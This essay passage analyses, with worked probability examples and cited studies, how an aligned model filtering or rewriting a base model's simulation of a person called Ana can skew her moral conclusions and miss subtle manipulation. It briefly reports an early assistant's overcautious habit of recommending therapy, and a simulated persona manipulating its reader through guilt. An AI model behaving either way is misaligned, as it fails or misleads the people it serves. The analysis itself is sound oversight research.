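Some people propose having a base model write as Ana and an aligned model filter its answers, since recognizing harm is easier than writing a faithful answer. But even a filter that can only reject answers can put its own values into the advice, because rejecting some answers more often than others changes the mix that remains.

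### How rejection changes the verdict

Let P(y) be the chance that the simulated Ana gives answer y, and a(y) the chance that the filter accepts it. After filtering, the chance of y is

P′(y) = P(y)a(y) ÷ Σ P(z)a(z),

where the sum covers every possible answer z and makes the new chances add up to 1.

Suppose the simulated Ana concludes in 60% of runs that strangers deserve equal help, and in 40% that kin come first. The filter accepts 90% of the answers that favour equal help and 45% of those that favour kin. Out of 100 runs, 54 answers favouring equal help and 18 favouring kin pass the filter, so the accepted answers split 75% to 25%.

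Suppose the reflection has five rounds, the filter accepts answers at these rates in each one, and a run survives only if it passes all five. The odds on equal help start at 1.5 to 1 and double every round, reaching 48 to 1, so 98% of the surviving runs favor equal help. The family would see an Ana who is almost certain about equal help for strangers, even though the filter wrote none of her answers.

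A standard method of safety training has the same mathematical form. Developers train a reward model, which scores answers according to people's preferences, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that this training approximates:

P′(y) = P(y) × exp(βr(y)) ÷ Z,

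where r(y) is the score, β sets how much the score counts, and Z rescales the chances. The filter's acceptance rate takes the place of exp(βr(y)), and five rounds of the same check have the effect of multiplying β by five. So a family that chose a base model to avoid safety training, then filtered it heavily, would bring back much of what that training does to opinions. A filter that accepts nearly everything would leave the base model's opinions almost as they were.

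### How much harm the filter removes

The filter can greatly reduce the share of harmful answers. Suppose 2% of the base model's answers are harmful, and the filter catches 95% of those and passes 90% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 answers, 10 of the 200 harmful ones get through, along with 8,820 of the 9,800 harmless ones. The harmful share falls from 2% to about 0.1%.

Over a reflection of 500 answers, an unfiltered Ana would almost certainly produce something harmful. With the filter, there would be about a 43% chance of at least one harmful answer getting through, if each answer carried the same independent risk. The family would still need to be careful, but far fewer harmful answers would reach them.

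The harmful answers that get past the filter are also likely to be the subtle ones. Suppose half of the 200 are open threats and half are quiet manipulation, and the filter catches 99% of the threats and 91% of the manipulation. It still catches 95% overall, but nine of the ten answers it misses are quiet manipulation. Ana might see no threats and conclude that the advice was safe.

In this example, the filter also rejects 980 harmless answers, about five for every harmful one it catches. Whether the filter changes the balance of Ana's views depends mostly on which harmless answers it rejects.

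### The condition for neutrality

A filter is neutral between views if it accepts harmless answers at the same rate whatever view they express:

P(accept | harmless, view v) = c for every view v.

The constant c then cancels when the chances are rescaled, so the harmless answers keep their original balance. A filter could reject half of all harmless answers and still meet this condition. If answers that favour kin were more likely to contain threats, removing the threatening answers would change the overall balance, but not the balance among the harmless answers.

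A filter's average acceptance rate doesn't show whether it is neutral. If 60% of harmless answers favor helping everyone equally and 40% favor kin, a filter that accepts 96% of the first group and 81% of the second accepts 90% overall. After one check, the accepted answers are split 64 to 36. If answers must pass five rounds, the split becomes 78 to 22.

The condition can't protect a view that the filter classifies as harmful in itself. Suppose the simulated Ana decides that people may delete digital minds whenever they like. If the filter classifies that conclusion as an endorsement of killing, it will reject every answer that reaches it, however calm the reasoning. The condition is still met, because under the filter's definition of harm no harmless answer expresses the view. Whoever chose that definition has settled part of the question before Ana considers it.

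A filter told to judge only the simulated Ana's methods of argument has to decide which kinds of persuasion are legitimate, and philosophers disagree about that. If the simulation reminds the real Ana of what her brother gave up for her, the reminder could be a manipulative appeal to guilt or a good reason for gratitude. Anyone who thinks gratitude creates special duties is more likely to call it a reason.

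Arguments for putting family first probably rely on such reminders more than arguments for treating everyone alike. Suppose 60% of the answers for kin contain a personal appeal and none of the answers for strangers do. A filter that accepts 90% of answers without an appeal and 15% of answers with one will accept

0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 15% = 45%

of the answers for kin and 90% of the answers for strangers. These are the rates in the first example, from a filter that never considers the conclusion. Making it more tolerant of personal appeals would reduce the tilt, but would also let through more real attempts to make Ana feel guilty.

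### A veto at the end, a veto at each step, and rewriting

The family could have the filter check only the final answer, which would limit the tilt from its values to one round of selection. But the reflection leading to that answer would run unchecked, and if the character had drifted on page 40, the filter would get only a polite conclusion. Ana would also need protection if she wanted to read those pages.

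A veto at each step has an advantage over checking only at the end because it can catch a manipulative line before it becomes part of the text. In the earlier example of a deceiver posing as Ana, one such line raised the deceiver's weight from 1% to about 34%. If the filter deletes the line and the model writes another draft, the weight returns to 1% because the deleted words no longer affect the model's output.

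But the simulated Ana may need to write things that look bad out of context. She might spend a page on the idea that strangers count for nothing, then explain why she rejects it. If a filter removes that page, it also removes what prompted her explanation, and the resulting Ana will never have considered the objection.

In the five-round example, a rejection ended the run. Suppose the model writes a new draft instead. If Ana's view is settled once the first page passes, the split stays at 75 to 25, and later drafts change only how she expresses that view. If her view can still change on later pages, each rejection gives it another chance to shift towards one the filter is more likely to pass.

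In Kang's Tandem model, a second model picks the best of several candidate answers, which is a stronger form of selection than a veto might be. If the second model always ranks answers that favour helping everyone equally above answers that favour kin, it picks one favouring kin only when all the candidates do. With five candidates, each with an independent 40% chance of favouring kin, that happens in about 1% of cases (0.4⁵).

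| Kind of check | Verdicts for equal help | Verdicts for kin first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% |
| One veto on the final answer | 75% | 25% |
| Five vetoes, any rejection ends the run | 98% | 2% |
| Five vetoes with new drafts, view settled on the first page | 75% | 25% |
| Best of five, checker always prefers equal help | 99% | 1% |

Rewriting gives the filter more power than any of these, because it can produce answers the simulated Ana would never have written. The evidence suggests that models are bad at removing only the cruelty while keeping Ana's point, even though that possibility makes rewriting seem the most considerate option.

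In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three commercial models use feedback from a human expert to revise 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021. They compared these revisions with the students' own. The students made small changes in various directions, while all three models made large changes in mostly the same direction. Even when asked only to correct grammar, the models changed the meaning significantly. One student had written that "perhaps" America was not ready for self-driving cars. A grammar edit removed "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could use the cars efficiently.

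The researchers also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a model. Essays by people who relied on it heavily were nearly 70% more likely to stay neutral. Participants chose how much to use the model, so part of this difference may come from the kind of person who relies on one. The comparison of student essays avoids this problem because people and models revised the same drafts.

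A rewriting filter could therefore turn a firm view about family into a balanced one without anyone intending it. Using a second company's model to correct the first would probably not help, since the three models in the study moved the essays in the same direction. If a page needs changing, it is safer to reject it and have the base model write another.

### Where an aligned model's idea of harm comes from

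If Marks and colleagues are right about the Assistant, its preferences and beliefs will affect its judgements as a filter as well as its conversations. Those preferences come partly from training on human ratings, which *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) describes as a hybrid of survey research and content moderation. Developers choose the raters, tell them in advance what counts as good behaviour, and discard or merge their disagreements. The process falls short of ordinary survey standards, for instance in defining the population that the raters represent. It also embeds moderation rules so deeply in the model that outsiders can hardly examine them.

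D'Alonzo and colleagues base this on a critical reading of OpenAI's public documents since 2017, not on tests of models as filters. Still, it points to a practical problem for Ana's family. If the filter keeps rejecting pages about duty to kin, they can ask it why, but they can't look up what the raters thought about family or how many disagreed.

The choice of raters can change what counts as harmful. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority's classification of harm for 18.6% of prompts. Training can also make a model too cautious. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), early versions of one assistant recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Its developers partly fixed this by training on more examples of helpfulness.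 A filter with some of the same tendency might reject pages in which Ana is merely angry with her brother.

### How well aligned models cover contested opinion

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how many of the public's viewpoints appear in a model's answer. They recruited 1,208 Americans and used 60 questions, some about politics and others about work, religion, family and personal values. Participants wrote their own views, voted on one another's statements and rated how well answers from eight aligned models represented them. The researchers grouped people by their votes and counted a viewpoint as covered if its holders gave an answer an average of at least 4 out of 5. A model's score is the average share of viewpoints covered:

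coverage = viewpoints represented ÷ all viewpoints found.

On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints, so an answer that satisfied the holders of two would score 0.33. The eight models averaged 0.39. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models represented it raised the score to only 0.687.

Weighting each viewpoint by the number of people who held it raised the average to 0.48. A model that covered only the most common viewpoint on each question would have scored 0.524, so the models often failed to satisfy even the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that noisier ratings in large groups may partly explain this.

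These scores measure what models write. A filter has an easier task because it only has to let a view through, and a model could accept a viewpoint it would never have mentioned. But the results suggest that the positions an aligned model treats as reasonable may leave out many that people hold. If the filter compares Ana's answer with its own version of a good one, it may reject an answer that expresses one of those missing views.

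A filter that seems politically neutral might not solve this. Across seven models and 15 questions, the models that people saw as less slanted tended to cover fewer viewpoints (r = −0.41). The correlation is weak evidence because it comes from only seven models, but a plausible explanation is that a single cautious answer from the political centre looks neutral and leaves most viewpoints out. A filter that preferred such answers would treat the left and the right equally but remove any conclusion that Ana held firmly.

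### What happens when models judge

*PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judging models that its own experiments had placed at different points on the political spectrum: Grok-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As a check, the judges scored three control answers, one clearly left-leaning, one clearly right-leaning and one balanced. Overall, the judges agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.84 to 0.91, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But they scored the balanced answer as left of centre and strongly penalized the right-leaning one. Three answers are too few to establish the size of the bias, but they do show that judges chosen for their different leanings can agree and still share a bias.

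A family can't assume that a filter will lean the same way as a typical chatbot. *MillStone* (2025) cites work by Rozado, who found that base models were relatively unbiased on political quizzes while fine-tuned models leaned left. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven openly available reward models on questions from American opinion surveys and found that they best matched people from the South with less formal education. Some of the difference may come from the methods or the models, which date from about 2023.

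Part of the tilt may come from the base model the filter is built on. Christian and colleagues gave ten leading reward models prompts such as a request for "the greatest thing ever" in one word, and had them score every word in their vocabularies. Reward models built on Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave higher scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom". The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama on identical preference data.

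For positive questions, the Gemma models also ranked words about care and loyalty higher, while the Llama models ranked words about fairness higher. This difference resembles the conflict between Ana's brother and her patients. The rankings cover single words rather than moral arguments, so they don't justify predicting that a Gemma filter will favour kin. But a Gemma filter and a Llama filter could tilt Ana's verdict differently even if they had the same later training.

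The evidence on kin and strangers is indirect. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked models what would be morally right, what people would do and what the model itself would decide. The models' own decisions followed their judgments of what was right, and gave more weight to care than their predictions of what people would do. *MoCa* (2023) found that preference training made models more inclined than people to sacrifice their own interests to benefit others. A filter that applies that standard to Ana may reject an answer in which she puts herself or her family first, although many people would defend that answer.

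A filter also has to detect bad intentions. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared how models and people judged someone who either disclosed what they knew or stayed silent. The two groups broadly agreed about which choices reflected well on the person's character, but models rated helpful motives 1.13 points higher than people did and competitive motives 1.07 points lower. An aligned filter might likewise overestimate how helpful a simulated Ana's motives were if she praised her reader to control her.

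Overall accuracy can hide differences like these. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, had six models classify hate speech and hateful memes while playing people with extreme political views. The assigned views hardly changed the models' accuracy but did change how readily they called something harmful. On an explicitly political task, the models tended to defend their assigned side. So a filter could score very well on a standard safety test and still fail the neutrality condition.

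Some biases have nothing to do with politics. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) summarizes research showing that judging models favour long answers and their own output. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), even strong judges were susceptible to several of the twelve biases tested. If Ana argues for strangers in three careful pages and for her brother in three sentences, a filter that favours length would favour the case for strangers. A filter that favours text like its own would favour a version of Ana who sounds like the Assistant.

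There is also evidence that models can judge fairly on some tasks. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used Claude to compare pairs of answers about international conflicts and score how inconsistently they treated the countries. The researchers repeated the scoring with another company's model, and part of it with the countries' names hidden. The main conclusions stayed the same, hiding the names changed the scores only slightly, and the judge agreed reasonably well with human annotators. But this judge had a narrow task with defined scales and had to support its scores with quotations. Asking a filter whether Ana's advice is harmful leaves much more room for the model's opinions to affect the result. Nobody seems to have measured, for different moral views, how often an aligned model rejects harmless conclusions from a base model speaking as a particular person.

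### Limiting what the filter may forbid

The family could replace the general question about harm with a short list of forbidden acts. The list might forbid the simulated Ana to threaten anyone, tell the real Ana to keep secrets from her family, invent events in her past or explain how to injure someone. The filter would have to quote the words that broke a rule. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gives some support for this approach. LLM judges' standards shifted with the pair of answers they were comparing, and having the judge write down its criteria first substantially reduced the problem. The family could read such criteria, though even stable criteria could be biased.

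A short list will miss some harm. Suppose it covers 60% of harmful answers and the filter catches 95% of those, while accepting 99% of harmless answers that favor equal help and 97% of those that favor kin. The harmful share would fall from 2% to about 0.9%, compared with 0.1% for the broader filter. In return, five rounds would shift the 60–40 split only to 62–38. But over fifty rounds that must all pass, the split would become about 81–19, so even a narrow filter shouldn't be able to end a long run with a single rejection.

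The family would also have to leave subtle manipulation off the list, because a rule against it requires the disputed judgement about which persuasion is legitimate. A list therefore suits a living Ana who can recognize when her simulated self is playing on her guilt. It would protect her much less if she were lonely or ill.

### Letting Ana set the rules

Ana could write the filter's rules herself. This removes one objection to filtering, since she would have chosen the values it enforces. She might allow reminders about her brother but forbid any mention of her mother's death, or ask the filter to let through every conclusion about digital minds. Researchers have worked on similar tools for ordinary online content. *Promptimizer* (2025), for example, concerns personal classifiers whose instructions users help refine.

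However, the ordinary Ana writes the rules, and she still has the ignorance and confusion that the reflection is supposed to correct. If she forbids any suggestion that she treated her brother badly, she may lose the most useful thing her simulated self could tell her. Rules about how the simulated Ana may speak carry less of this risk than rules about what she may conclude. If Ana has died, her family would have to write the rules, and her brother would have an obvious interest in them.

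The filter also has to follow the rules. Elle used instructions to try to steer reward models towards particular groups' opinions, and found no evidence that this overcame the models' biases. The models that Civelli and colleagues tested did change their judgements when they were assigned a political identity, perhaps because general-purpose models respond better to instructions. Before relying on her rules, Ana could test the filter on about thirty pages she has already sorted into acceptable and unacceptable.

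### Using several filters

Another option is to combine filters with different values. Suppose a second filter has the opposite tilt and accepts 45% of harmless answers favoring equal help and 90% of those favoring kin. If the filters' decisions are independent and an answer needs approval from both, harmless answers on each side pass 40.5% of the time. The split stays at 60–40, but nearly 60% of the harmless answers are lost. If approval from either filter is enough, harmless answers on each side pass 94.5% of the time, but the harmful share rises to about 0.2% because a harmful answer has two chances to get through.

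This works because the second filter's bias is equal and opposite to the first's, which nobody can arrange in practice. The judges in *PoliticsBench* were supposed to have different biases, but they still penalized the same answer. Adding more filters won't correct the bias if they all share it.

Judges' mistakes also overlap. One of the works cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of judging panels, has the title "Nine judges, two effective votes". By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r are worth about

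n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent ones. Nine judges are therefore worth only two if r is about 0.44. Choosing models from different developers should lower r somewhat. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) used judges from China, the European Union and the United States, on the grounds that a judge's own leanings are "inseparable from its labels" when the subject is politically contested.

Assigning different outlooks to the filters takes fewer resources. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), simulated jurors with conservative views rated the same cases as more severe than jurors with liberal views did, so assigned values can produce real disagreement. But someone has to choose which outlooks to include. One proposal is to admit every view within the range of reasonable public opinion, though *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) warns that a badly drawn range gives false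 balance. A long reflection might also lead Ana to a good idea that hardly anyone holds yet, and a panel based on present public opinion would not represent it.

### Keeping a log of rejections

The family could also keep every rejected answer, with the rule it broke and the words that broke it. Comparing acceptance rates for kin and strangers would then test the neutrality condition directly. The gap between 90% and 45% would be obvious after a few dozen answers on each side. A gap between 99% and 97% would need about 400 on each side to reach two standard errors, the usual rough threshold for ruling out chance.

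Such a comparison is fair only if the answers are the same apart from their conclusions. A person could write matched pairs of answers, one arguing for kin and the other arguing equally well for strangers, and submit both to the filter. A model shouldn't write the pairs, given what Abdulhai and colleagues found about editing. The family could also adapt the idea of hiding names by replacing "brother" with "a man", but this would remove the relationship that makes the argument about kin worth considering.

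A log also has drawbacks, because it would collect the most manipulative things the simulated Ana wrote, and the real Ana would probably be curious about it. She could instead see only the number of rejections and the rule behind each one, while someone she trusted read the full text. That person would need time to read hundreds of pages and no stake in the answer, which rules out her brother.

Someone also has to decide which view each rejected answer expressed and whether it was harmless. A model could do most of the sorting, but its errors might favour the same side as the filter's. Grief-Albert and colleagues used a model to sort their survey replies and told it not to interpret a reply as more socially desirable than it was. The family could give their model the same instruction. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, recommends checking automated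 judges against people, especially on perspectives unfamiliar to the judge. Ana's views would be least familiar in the later pages of a long reflection, so a person should read more of the rejections from those pages.
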